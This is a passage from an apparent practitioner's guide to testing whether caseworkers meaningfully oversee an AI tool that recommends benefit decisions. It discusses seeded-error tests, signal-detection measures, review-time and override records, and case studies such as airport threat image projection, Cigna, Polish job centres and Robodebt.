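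Ghanem recommends keeping test cases secret and rotating them, since anyone who learns them can prepare for the test. Even then, seeded errors may be easier to catch than the tool's own. The office could check this with Ghanem's proposed coincident-failure ratio, which divides the share of the AI's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently seeded errors that they miss. If caseworkers miss 15% of seeded errors, and second review shows that they missed 30% of the tool's own, the ratio is 2. Either the seeded errors were too easy or the tool's errors are persuasive in a way the seeded ones were not. In both cases, the seeded test alone would make the oversight look better than it is.

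### Have reviewers become reluctant, or worse at spotting errors?

Suppose caseworkers caught 85% of seeded errors at launch and catch 60% a year later. They may have lost the ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, or they may still be able to but need more evidence before they object. The false-alarm rate helps to distinguish the two explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to this problem. The theory's two standard measures are:

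*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. As in the research on rare targets, *d*′ is sensitivity and *c* is the criterion. Sensitivity is zero if reviewers object equally often to wrong and correct outputs. The criterion is positive if they are reluctant to object and negative if they object readily.

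At launch, *H* was 0.85 and *F* was 0.10. Since *z*(0.85) is 1.04 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28, *d*′ is 1.04 + 1.28, or about 2.3, and *c* is −½(1.04 − 1.28), or 0.12. The table compares the launch results with two possible results a year later. The override rates assume that 5% of the tool's recommendations are wrong.

| | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | *c* | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.85 | 0.10 | 2.3 | 0.12 | 13.8% |
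| A year later, reluctant to object | 0.60 | 0.02 | 2.3 | 0.90 | 4.9% |
| A year later, worse at spotting errors | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.51 | 12.5% |

The reluctant caseworkers can tell correct recommendations from wrong ones as well as they could at launch, but they now object to far fewer of both. The caseworkers in the last row object to as many correct recommendations as before and catch fewer wrong ones. Their *c* also rises, but only because it is measured from the midpoint between how suspicious correct and wrong recommendations look. Wrong recommendations now look less suspicious to them, which lowers the midpoint.

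By tracking the override rate, the office would notice the reluctance but could easily miss the loss of ability. The reluctance lowers the rate by almost two-thirds, while the loss of ability lowers it by less than a tenth, well short of the one-third change suggested earlier as a trigger.

The remedies differ because encouraging people to object has different effects in the two cases. If the reluctant caseworkers object more readily until they again catch 85% of errors, they will also object to about 10% of correct recommendations, as they did at launch. If the caseworkers with a *d*′ of 1.5 do the same, they will object to about 31% of correct recommendations. In 1,000 claims with 50 errors, that is roughly 290 mistaken objections, compared with 95 for the first group. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses the same measures to study AI models that check other models' work, also warns that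 the two kinds of change have opposite design implications.

If caseworkers are reluctant to object, the office should find out what discourages them. They may have come to expect very few errors, or they may be under pressure not to disagree. If their *d*′ is lower, the office should consider training them on the errors they miss and giving them more practice without the tool. But missing information or too little time can also lower *d*′, so the assessor can repeat the test with every document open and no time limit. If *d*′ recovers, the office should fix the working conditions before paying for a course.

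#### When *d*′ can mislead

The formula for *d*′ assumes that wrong outputs vary as much in how suspicious they look as correct outputs do. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that this assumption fails in airport screening. They had 31 screeners judge 128 X-ray images, sometimes with instructions to object more readily than usual. The instructions should have changed only the criterion, but *d*′ fell as well. Another measure stayed constant:

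*d*ₐ = √(2/(1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(*H*) − *s* × *z*(*F*)]

Here *s* is the spread of suspicion among harmless bags divided by the spread among bags with a prohibited item. If the spreads are equal, *s* is 1 and *d*ₐ equals *d*′. In a second experiment with 124 screeners, *s* averaged 0.54, perhaps because some prohibited items are much harder to recognise than others.

In the benefits office, setting *s* to 0.5 gives a *d*ₐ of 2.1 at launch, 1.6 for the reluctant caseworkers and 1.1 for the others. The apparently pure reluctance might therefore include some loss of ability. Sterchi and colleagues recommend looking at *H* and *F* first, then calculating sensitivity with *s* at both 1 and 0.5 if the two rates have moved in the same direction. If *H* falls and *F* stays the same, performance has worsened at either value of *s*.

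The airport value of *s* may not apply to benefit claims, and Sterchi and colleagues caution against applying it automatically even to other X-ray tasks. But errors in claims probably also vary in difficulty, from an obvious misreading of a payslip to the subtle misuse of a rule. The office could estimate *s* for its own work by asking caseworkers to rate their confidence in each test decision.

### How many test cases are enough?

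If caseworkers catch 34 of 40 seeded errors, the measured catch rate is 85%, but the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases:

[*p* + *u*²/(2*n*) ± *u*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *u*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *u*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *u* is 1.96. The interval runs from about 71% to 93% for 34 out of 40, and from about 81% to 88% for 340 out of 400. With 40 cases in each test, a fall from 85% to 60% is unlikely to be chance, but a fall from 85% to 75% could be.

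Measuring the false-alarm rate can take even more cases. If caseworkers object to one of 50 correct recommendations, the measured rate is 2%, but the interval extends from under 1% to just over 10%. The office could not tell whether caseworkers had become reluctant to object, with a rate of 2%, or were still at the launch rate of 10%. With four objections to 200 correct recommendations, the interval narrows to about 1% to 5%.

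Ordinary work can supply many of these correct cases with little effort. Most recommendations are right, so the assessor can examine only the objections and count the mistaken ones. The assessor must leave out changes made for other reasons, such as a new document from the claimant.

Small tests also produce scores of 0% or 100%, for which *z* has no finite value. A common correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of cases. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), an experiment on whether people can tell AI teammates from humans, uses this correction. With it, a caseworker who catches all 20 seeded errors has an *H* of 20.5/21, or about 98%. The correction makes the calculation possible, but 20 cases are still a small sample.

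### Threat image projection in airports

Airport security has used seeded errors for decades. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' bags. Cormier and Fobes evaluated TIP's effectiveness for the US Federal Aviation Administration in the 1990s. The system typically adds a false threat to between 1% and 4% of bags. When a screener presses a button to report something suspicious, the system immediately reveals whether the threat was false. If it was, the screener must inspect the bag again without the false image, since the bag could also contain a real threat. The benefits office would need the same rule if it seeded errors into live claims.

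At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum TIP score to retrain and pass an image test before they resume work.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Reliability is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. Averaged over eight half-year periods, a score needed about 125 false threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. The researchers advise accepting 0.7 only for a first indication or for comparing groups, and requiring at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual.

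These numbers show how little a short test can reveal about one caseworker. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test, and it matched the airport data well:

*r*₂ = *kr*₁/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*₁)

Here *r*₁ is the reliability of the original test and *k* is the new test's length divided by the original's. For a test with 20 cases instead of 125, *k* is 0.16, so the reliability is 0.16 × 0.7/(1 − 0.84 × 0.7), or about 0.27. If caseworkers' scores behaved like screeners' scores, nearly three-quarters of the variation between them would be due to chance. The office could reasonably combine everyone's results to judge the team, but it should not discipline a caseworker over a test of 20 errors.

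An office can test caseworkers on more cases by seeding errors continuously. If 2% of a caseworker's 120 daily claims contained a seeded error, the caseworker would review 125 seeded cases in about 52 working days and 214 in about 89. Continuous seeding would also make errors less rare, which may help caseworkers stay alert. But an office that seeds errors only in the fortnight before a reassessment may measure caseworkers at their most alert and learn little about the rest of the year.

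#### Do the scores predict real performance?

Buser and colleagues also compared TIP scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of finding the item. That would raise the chance of finding it from 79%, the average in these tests, to about 85%. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues had found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another. The new result is stronger evidence that TIP distinguishes better screeners from worse ones, though it comes from a single airport.

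The scores still overstate how many real threats screeners find. Screeners caught a larger share of the false threats than of the real items in covert tests, so a screener with a TIP score of 90% probably finds fewer than 90% of real threats. One reason may be that some false threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images. After correction for the way the images were sampled, 34% showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats added to bags. Screeners might learn to look for the flaws instead of the threats. A seeded benefit claim could have similar giveaways, such as a round income figure or a missing letter history.

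Reviewers may also score higher because they recognize test items they have seen before. The average TIP score at the airport rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from better detection and how much from recognizing repeated images. As more screeners approached the maximum score, the test also became worse at distinguishing between them. The number of false threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 grew from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. This makes the test more informative but makes scores harder to compare over time, since a lower score could reflect harder images. The benefits office could keep some cases at a constant difficulty, changing their names and figures, while it replaces others.

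TIP also provides little information about mistaken objections. Screeners reject bags for other reasons, such as bottles of liquid, so the researchers could not calculate false-alarm rates or *d*′. They also advise against replacing covert tests with TIP, partly because a screener may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports no false threat in it. An office that relied on seeded errors could supplement them with occasional test claims submitted from outside, which would go through the tool like any other claim.

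### Indicators to follow between tests

Ghanem lists seven conditions for effective human review, each with an indicator that should reveal a failure. The table summarises them and adds a weakness of each indicator.

| Condition | Indicator | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on seeded errors without AI help | Whether reviewers catch errors after seeing the AI's answer |
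| Time | Typical review time compared with the time available, and length of the queue | A few difficult cases that get too little time |
| Information | Missing fields in decision records | Information that is present but hard to find |
| Judgement before the AI's answer | Share of decisions with a prior judgement, and how often it differs from the AI's | Quick guesses entered to reveal the answer |
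| Vigilance | Catch rate on seeded errors over time, and override rate compared with the AI's measured error rate | Kinds of error that nobody has seeded |
| Independence | Reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest | Informal pressure from colleagues |
| Authority to halt | Time taken to stop the system in exercises | Reluctance to stop it when the delay is costly |

The framework includes no new experiment or passing scores, so its indicators are reasoned proposals. The competence and vigilance rows are the most useful pair for testing skill. If caseworkers still catch 85% of errors without the tool but their catch rate with it falls to 60%, more training in benefit rules is unlikely to solve the problem.

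### Does training against automation bias work?

Subject knowledge alone may not protect reviewers from an AI system's influence. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to decide whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. A control group worked without AI. Three groups received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and two of these groups also had explanations or tools for exploring alternatives. A fifth group could explore the evidence with AI support but saw no recommendation. Everyone completed ten rounds with feedback and then ten without.

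Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. However, the three groups that received recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than the control group, while the group without recommendations did not shift significantly. People who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their knowledge had no effect on how much evidence they required. A course in benefit rules might likewise raise caseworkers' *d*′ and leave their *c* unchanged.

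The experiment is only indirect evidence about oversight. The participants were members of the public, and a "hit" meant finding a theme, not catching an AI error, so the lower threshold does not measure willingness to object to the AI. Sensitivity improved in every group between the two phases, which suggests that practice with feedback helps. But sessions typically lasted 35 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement would last for months.

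Regular practice on cases where the tool is wrong may work better than telling reviewers about automation bias. In the field experiment by Epping and colleagues described earlier, people missed fewer cancerous cells when their practice images contained more of them and came with feedback. Ghanem also cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey as evidence that people who have stopped monitoring a reliable system closely become vigilant again when its reliability varies. Neither finding shows how long the benefit lasts after the practice stops.

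An office that buys a course to reduce automation bias should therefore test whether it works. It could randomly divide 20 caseworkers into two groups of ten, test everyone, and give the course to one group. It would retest both groups on new cases two weeks and six months later, then train the second group. If each caseworker's test included 20 seeded errors, each group would face 200 per test. That is enough to reveal a large effect, although 200 answers from ten people provide less information than 200 answers from different people.

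The office should compare false-alarm rates as well as catch rates. Suppose the course raises the catch rate from 60% to 75% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 20%. *d*′ stays at about 1.5, so the caseworkers have become more suspicious without getting better at recognising errors. The office might still accept that result if a wrongful refusal does far more harm than a delay. If the catch rate is back at 60% after six months, the office would have to repeat the course more often or replace it with continuous practice.

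## Do reviewers have the time, information and authority to disagree?

A caseworker who can recognise a wrong refusal may still let it through because the queue is too long, the payslip is hard to get, or a colleague who objected last month got into trouble. Job descriptions and written procedures seldom reveal these problems, so the assessor has to follow real claims through the office, and sometimes change the working conditions to see whether caseworkers catch more or fewer wrong refusals.

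### The Dutch authority's questions

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a guide by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, covers decisions about people that have legal or similarly significant effects. EU data protection law restricts such decisions when they are solely automated, and the guide is meant to help organisations make sure that a person really contributes to them. The authority consulted on a draft in March 2025 and published the final version in July.

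The table uses the draft's questions on the parts that matter most here. The draft calls reviewers "assessors". The benefits office's answers in the third column are invented.

| Component | What the authority asks | An answer that should worry an assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | When does a person step in, and has the algorithm already produced a complete outcome? | The caseworker first sees the claim when the refusal letter is ready to send |
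| Workload | How long do reviewers usually take, how many cases do they handle, and is there a daily minimum? | Everyone must close 120 claims a day, whatever is in them |
| Authority | How often do reviewers overrule the algorithm, what gets in their way, and what happens to them afterwards? | The procedure allows overrides, but nobody remembers one that stood |
| Testing and monitoring | Does the organisation track overrides and objections, try out misleading data, and change the process in response? | The office counts overrides and files the figure |

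The authority considers human intervention less meaningful if the person only checks a finished outcome, especially when it is unclear how the algorithm reached it. A teacher who sees a pupil already labelled a "slacker" is in a weaker position than one who sees several facts about the pupil and draws a conclusion. A thorough analysis of a finished outcome can still count as meaningful intervention, but the benefits office could strengthen its process by having caseworkers confirm the income figures before the tool calculates a recommendation. This would expose a misread back payment earlier.

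Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the final version also lists timing, workload, authority and monitoring. It describes the guide as "mandating" some of its measures, which is too strong, because the press release for the final version, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), presents the guide as practical help, and the draft says it is not a checklist. An organisation could ignore a question that does not fit its process, though it should expect the regulator to be interested in the answers.

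### Comparing the time available with the time needed

In a seven-hour day, a reviewer with 50 cases has about eight minutes for each, and one with 500 has about 50 seconds. Whether that is enough time depends on what the reviewer has to judge. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) contrasts confirming that a photograph shows someone driving, which takes a moment, with deciding whether the driver is breaking the law.

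The assessor therefore needs to measure how long a competent judgement takes. Several experienced caseworkers can decide a sample of closed claims, with no other cases waiting, while the assessor times each decision. The sample should include difficult claims in their normal proportion. Only correct decisions should count, because the time spent on a wrong decision is a poor guide to how long a correct one takes. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens similarly suggests going through the process with reviewers several times, using synthetic data if necessary.

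Suppose a simple claim takes two minutes, a claim with payslips takes seven, and 40% of claims have payslips. The average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 7, or four minutes. At 120 claims a day, a caseworker needs 480 minutes and has 400. If they give every claim the basic two minutes, 160 minutes remain for checking payslips. At five minutes each, that is enough for 32 of the 48 claims that have them. The payslips in the other 16 go unchecked, which across 20 caseworkers comes to 320 claims a day.

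A quota of 100 claims would fit the average day exactly, but would be too high on any day with more payslips than usual. An hour of other duties, such as telephone calls, leaves 340 minutes, enough for 85 claims. The EDPS checklist recommends giving reviewers no other tasks while they are overseeing a system. It also recommends mandatory "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. An office has to subtract these periods from the working day before it sets a quota.

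### What logged review times can and cannot show

Most case-handling software can record the time between opening a case and deciding it. Very short times are more informative than long ones. If opening and comparing the payslips takes five minutes, a caseworker who approved a claim after 40 seconds did not check them in that session. The caseworker might have read the file beforehand, so the assessor should ask, but earlier reading is unlikely to explain hundreds of such approvals.

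A long review time proves much less, because the claim may have stayed open while the caseworker answered a call or had lunch. Staff who know a manager watches the times can also leave a claim open deliberately. Records of which documents they opened are better evidence, although the programmers in the eye-tracking study mentioned earlier sometimes misread evidence that was on their screens.

An average review time can hide rushed decisions. If a caseworker spends 20 seconds on each of nine claims and 30 minutes on the tenth, the average is 198 seconds, close to the 200 seconds that the office's schedule allows. The assessor should instead measure the share of claims decided in less than the minimum time needed for a proper check.

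#### The dispute over Cigna's claim reviews

Even a very short average review time can be open to dispute. In March 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that, according to internal documents, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A system called PXDX flagged mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the tests or treatments Cigna would pay for. Former employees said that doctors then signed off the denials in batches without opening patients' files.

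Cigna disputed this account, saying the system checked whether doctors had submitted the correct codes for common, low-cost procedures and helped it pay them faster. It also said the review happened after treatment, so nobody was denied care. Patients filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California that July. In 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed, which did not settle whether the allegations were true.

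If the figure is right, the doctors can't have read individual medical records. Whether they needed to depends on the task. A batch signature might be enough for matching codes against a published list, but it would be plainly inadequate if patients had been promised a doctor's judgement about whether their treatment was medically necessary. Before looking at review times, the assessor should therefore write down what judgement the reviewer is supposed to make. Otherwise an organisation can defend almost any speed by redefining the task afterwards.

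#### Who gets the reviewer's time?

Reviewers may also divide their time very unevenly between people. In 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published findings from 30 employers that used automated recruitment tools. Many of these tools score how well each applicant fits the job. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers believed the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose candidates themselves. The ICO concluded that in practice the employers were making solely automated decisions.

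In one ICO case study, a manager has been trained to review every applicant, each marked red, amber or green. The manager concentrates on the green ones, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. The same manager can therefore be meaningfully involved in one applicant's case but not in another's.

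Suppose reviewers spend five minutes on each of 100 green applicants, one minute on each of 200 amber ones, and three seconds on each of 700 red ones. The average review lasts about 44 seconds, but most applicants get only three seconds. An assessor should separate review times by the AI's recommendation and look most closely at the outcome that harms people. In the benefits office, this means comparing review times for refusals and awards.

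The ICO's evidence is less precise than its conclusion. The ICO says it frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to review low scorers, and that employers could not consistently show how they prevented this, but it does not say what share of applicants was affected. It also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. The exact figure deserves some caution because the survey came from Zinc, which sells background checks. Still, employers with better records could have produced them, and many apparently had none that helped.

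The ICO expects employers either to involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or to apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions. It rejects the argument that human involvement in designing the scoring model is enough, because the design happens long before anyone applies.

### Do reviewers see evidence that the AI did not produce?

To test this, the assessor can sit beside a caseworker, open one claim, and trace each item on the screen to its source. A payslip or a letter from the claimant is independent of the tool. The income total, summary, explanation and confidence score all come from the tool. A caseworker who sees only those can judge whether the tool's account is coherent, but not whether it is true. For example, "Monthly income of 2,400 exceeds the limit of 2,000" looks correct to a caseworker who can't see that 700 of it was a one-off back payment.

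Explanations can even make reviewers' decisions less accurate. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians read patient descriptions and chose antidepressant treatments. When the AI's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices were significantly less accurate. Confidence scores, which the EDPS checklist recommends displaying, can help reviewers decide where to look first, but an AI system can assign a high score to a figure it has misread.

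Reviewers may need evidence that is not in the file. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of an empty address field, which an algorithm might treat as suspicious although the person has a protected address. The assessor should check whether reviewers can contact the person and then correct the data. The authority also warns that a request for more information can burden the person, so an office should not measure the quality of oversight by how often reviewers contact people.

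#### Does the evidence arrive in time?

For each correction in a sample, the assessor can record when the independent evidence reached the reviewer, when the reviewer decided, when the correction entered the system, and when the original decision took effect. If the office made 60 corrections last month and 42 of them arrived after the letter had gone out, only 30% prevented the wrong decision from taking effect. The other 42 may still have helped claimants.

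The assessor also has to check whether the AI's output does harm before anyone reviews it. If the benefits office suspends payments as soon as the tool flags a claim, a caseworker who clears the claim a week later is too late to prevent a missed rent payment.

In a letter of 8 August 2025, the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), asked the country's tax authority, the Belastingdienst, for a plan under which selecting someone as a risk would have significant consequences only after meaningful human intervention. The Belastingdienst summarised the regulator's concern as being that such intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority had not yet been able to demonstrate that it did. An organisation without records of its reviews can't show which of these two failings it has.

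#### Is the problem time or information?

Lack of time and lack of information are easy to confuse, because a document that takes five minutes to open is effectively missing for someone with three minutes. The assessor can separate them by giving caseworkers comparable seeded errors under four conditions, assigned at random. These catch rates are invented:

| | Payslips in another system | Payslips open on the screen |
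|---|---|---|
| Normal time limit (3 minutes 20 seconds) | 45% | 75% |
| No time limit | 80% | 85% |

Here either remedy would recover most of the missed errors. Putting the payslips on the screen is probably cheaper than hiring enough staff to remove the time pressure, and it raises the catch rate to 75%. The office needs around 100 cases in each condition to distinguish 75% from 45% with confidence. Caseworkers will know when they have no time limit and may try harder, so the catch rates in the bottom row are likely to be somewhat inflated.

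### Tracing real overrides

The assessor tests reviewers' authority by following every override from, say, the past three months to its final outcome, because a written procedure that allows overrides does not show that reviewers can override decisions in practice. The assessor records whether each override stood, who reversed it and why if it did not, how long this took, and what happened to the caseworker.

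Suppose caseworkers overrode the tool 200 times. Supervisors reversed 60 of the overrides and another 30 came too late, so only 110, or 55%, changed the outcome. If caseworkers object to 60% of the tool's wrong recommendations, and correct objections succeed as often as mistaken ones, the office prevents only 33% of the errors. Its seeded-error tests could still show a catch rate of 60%, unless testers follow each objection through the supervisor's queue.

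Supervisors may be catching caseworkers' mistakes, so reversals are not always bad. To check, another qualified person can decide the 60 reversed cases without knowing what anyone else decided. If the caseworkers were right in 45 of them, the supervisors are undoing good oversight. If the caseworkers were right in only ten, the problem is more likely to be their skill.

The trace cannot show objections that caseworkers were afraid to make. Their reluctance may appear in the test results as a higher criterion with an unchanged *d*′, though low expectations of error would produce the same pattern. The office could uncover these objections by letting caseworkers register disagreement without overriding the tool. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), a summary of responses to the Dutch consultation, mentions this option. Another respondent wanted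 organisations to set out the steps a reviewer can take when in doubt. If registered doubts increased while the override rate stayed flat, the office would have a strong reason to investigate.

#### Why Polish clerks rarely changed a profile

Polish job centres used an automated system to profile unemployed people between 2014 and 2019, according to GISWatch, an annual report series on digital rights. Staff conducted a computer-based interview, and the system scored each answer from 0 to 8. The total determined a person's profile and what help they could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that the system used eight pieces of information from registration and 15 from the interview. The system put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

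Clerks could change the profile but seldom did. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, has reported that they changed fewer than one in 100 profiles.

The explanations differ in emphasis. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens attributes the low number to fear of punishment. It relies on *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), a study of how staff oversaw the system. According to the staff handbook, the system recorded every change. One client adviser remembered a trainer, who had helped design the tool, warning staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". The EDPS adds heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidance on when to override, and reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In her later study of the same system, Sztandar-Sztanderska identifies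 policy, organisational, professional and technological influences on oversight.

Fear probably contributed to the low override rate, since the handbook, the trainer and the managers all discouraged overrides. But the evidence for the trainer's warning is one person's memory, and nobody can say how many overrides were missing without knowing how many profiles were wrong. Clerks may also have interfered more than the low rate suggests. They conducted the interview and chose from fixed answers, 22 of them for one question, so a clerk who disliked the likely result could in principle have picked a different answer without it being counted as an override.

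The high agreement rate for VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, is ambiguous for the same reason. The EDPS cites an external audit that found police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases.

### What does an override cost the reviewer?

Disagreeing can hurt a reviewer's performance record simply because it takes longer. Suppose approving a recommendation takes one click, while overriding it takes eight minutes because the caseworker must write a justification and call a supervisor. A caseworker who overrides five claims a day spends 40 minutes doing so, which is the time allowed for 12 claims. If the daily target is 120 claims, the most careful caseworker will look like the slowest. The office can remove this penalty by counting working time instead of closed claims, or by crediting caseworkers for the time overrides take.

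Performance targets did serious damage in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019. The system compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, and often issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, investigations found that many processed them without proper review, influenced by policies and targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. These employees could in theory have overridden the system, but clearer permission to do so would not have helped much while the targets stayed in place.

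Reviewers may also follow the organisation's interests without being given an explicit target. The EDPS cites a study by Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's research centre, which included experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Participants did not tend to prefer an AI system designed to be fair over one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. An assessor should therefore read both the oversight procedure and what managers tell staff about costs and volumes.

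Personnel records can show whether caseworkers are penalized for objecting. The assessor might compare appraisals, bonuses, shifts and contract renewals for caseworkers who override often and those who rarely do. A team of 20 is too small for this comparison to prove much, but even one case of someone losing a bonus over slow, correct decisions is worth following up.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that reviewers should not be punished for mistakes they make when overriding the algorithm, but that the organisation must be able to check the quality of their work. These aims conflict somewhat, and the authority admits that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm. An organisation could reduce the conflict by using test results for feedback and training. It could also review wrong approvals as strictly as wrong overrides, because if it audits only overrides, reviewers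 will always be safer agreeing with the algorithm.

### Can a reviewer stop the whole system?

Overriding decisions one at a time does little to stop an error that affects thousands of claims. If an update makes the tool misread back payments, each of the 20 caseworkers may correct a few wrong refusals while the rest still reach claimants. The EDPS checklist recommends a formal mechanism that lets reviewers halt the entire system, without risk of reprisal, when they suspect a systemic problem.

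The assessor can test this by planting several claims with the same serious error for a caseworker to act on during an ordinary working day. The assessor records how long the caseworker takes to recognise the pattern and reach someone who can stop the tool, and whether anyone tries to talk them out of it. The assessor should then stop a test copy, or the real tool at a quiet time, to check that letters already in the queue are not sent, because some "stop" functions may only prevent new recommendations.

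At full caseload the office makes 2,400 decisions in 400 minutes, or six a minute. If stopping the tool takes 90 minutes, the office makes another 540 decisions in that time. The delay does less harm if the office holds all its letters until the evening than if payments or suspensions take effect immediately.

If nobody can process claims without the tool, stopping it will leave people without money, and a sensible caseworker will hesitate to do it. The exercise should therefore include a few hours of processing claims by hand. The office should also decide in advance who may restart the tool and on what evidence, so that a manager worried about the backlog can't simply switch it back on.

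### What to ask in confidential interviews

It took an interview to discover the Polish trainer's warning to staff. An override log would have shown few changes but not the warning, and the written rules would have shown that staff could make changes.

Interviews work best when they ask about events. An assessor can ask a caseworker to describe the last time they thought the tool was wrong, what they did, who they told, and what happened afterwards. This will reveal more than asking "Do you feel free to disagree?", which invites a polite yes. Asking what advice they would give a new colleague about overrides often brings out the unwritten rules. Supervisors need interviews too. They may be discouraging overrides because someone above them complains whenever overrides rise.

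Someone outside the caseworkers' management chain should conduct the interviews and keep the notes. In a small team, even an anonymous remark can identify its author, so the assessor may have to report only themes that several people raised. The assessor should also explain beforehand what they can't keep confidential, such as evidence that claimants are in immediate danger.

Accounts of pressure still need checking against the records. If three caseworkers say that a supervisor reverses every override, the records will show whether that's true. If they say they stopped objecting because it was pointless, the records may show that overrides fell after a run of reversals. Interviews can't replace seeded errors as a test of whether people catch mistakes.

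## Does the level of oversight match the risk at each stage?

Caseworkers with enough skill, time and authority can still fail to protect claimants if the office has them approve each harmless payment while refusals go out unchecked. An assessor also has to check whether each kind of decision gets the right level of oversight. That level may change between the pilot and routine use.

### What determines the oversight level?

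Canada's directive ties human involvement to the impact of a decision, but several other things matter too.

| Factor | What calls for closer oversight | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | One error can do serious harm | A wrongful refusal leaves someone unable to pay rent |
| Reversibility | Nobody can fully undo the effect | A back payment does not reverse an eviction |
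| Time to react | The effect follows soon after the output | Refusal letters go out the same evening |
| Volume | One fault can repeat across many cases | The tool misreads every back payment |
| Freedom to act | The system acts without waiting for a person | The tool suspends payments itself |
| Visibility of errors | A wrong output looks like a right one | The income total is plausible but wrong |

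These factors also affect which kind of oversight can work. A caseworker monitoring automatic payments can stop a wrong one only if they notice it before it goes out. If payments go out within seconds, the office has to approve them beforehand, build in a delay, or accept that it can only correct errors later.

Some errors show up only across many cases. If the tool wrongly refuses self-employed claimants slightly more often than others, each refusal may look reasonable. An analyst comparing refusal rates is more likely to find the problem than a caseworker signing off each decision.

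Checking results afterwards depends on how quickly they come in. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, a developer of airline crew-planning software found AI most valuable in real-time recovery from disruption, where feedback takes seconds, and least valuable in monthly planning, where it takes weeks. The benefits office may wait months for an appeal to reveal a wrongful refusal, so relying on appeals alone would be risky.

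The factors change during a project. In a pilot the volume is low, but the office doesn't yet know which errors the tool makes or how easy they are to spot, so there is good reason to have a person approve everything it produces. In routine use the office knows more, at least until the next update, but each fault affects more people. The last claims before the tool is retired may need closer oversight again.

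### How many errors get through?

The basic calculation, already used in the example of the more accurate model, is:

Errors that get through = cases × model error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose the office pilots its tool on 1,000 disability claims a month. The tool gets 8% of them wrong, and caseworkers catch 75% of the errors, so 20 errors a month get through (1,000 × 0.08 × 0.25).

The office then extends the tool to all 10,000 monthly disability claims. A better model gets 3% wrong, but caseworkers have become less attentive and catch only 50% of the errors, so 150 errors (10,000 × 0.03 × 0.50) get through each month. To keep the number at 20, caseworkers would have to catch about 93% of the errors.

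The expansion may still have been the right decision. A claimant's chance of an uncorrected error has fallen from 2% to 1.5%. Caseworkers also made errors when they decided the 9,000 claims outside the pilot by hand. If they got 2% of those wrong, the office was already making 180 errors a month on top of the pilot's 20, so the expansion prevents 50 a month. If they got 1% wrong, the expansion adds 40. The office needs to know its error rate without the tool to tell which is true.

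#### Counting serious errors for more

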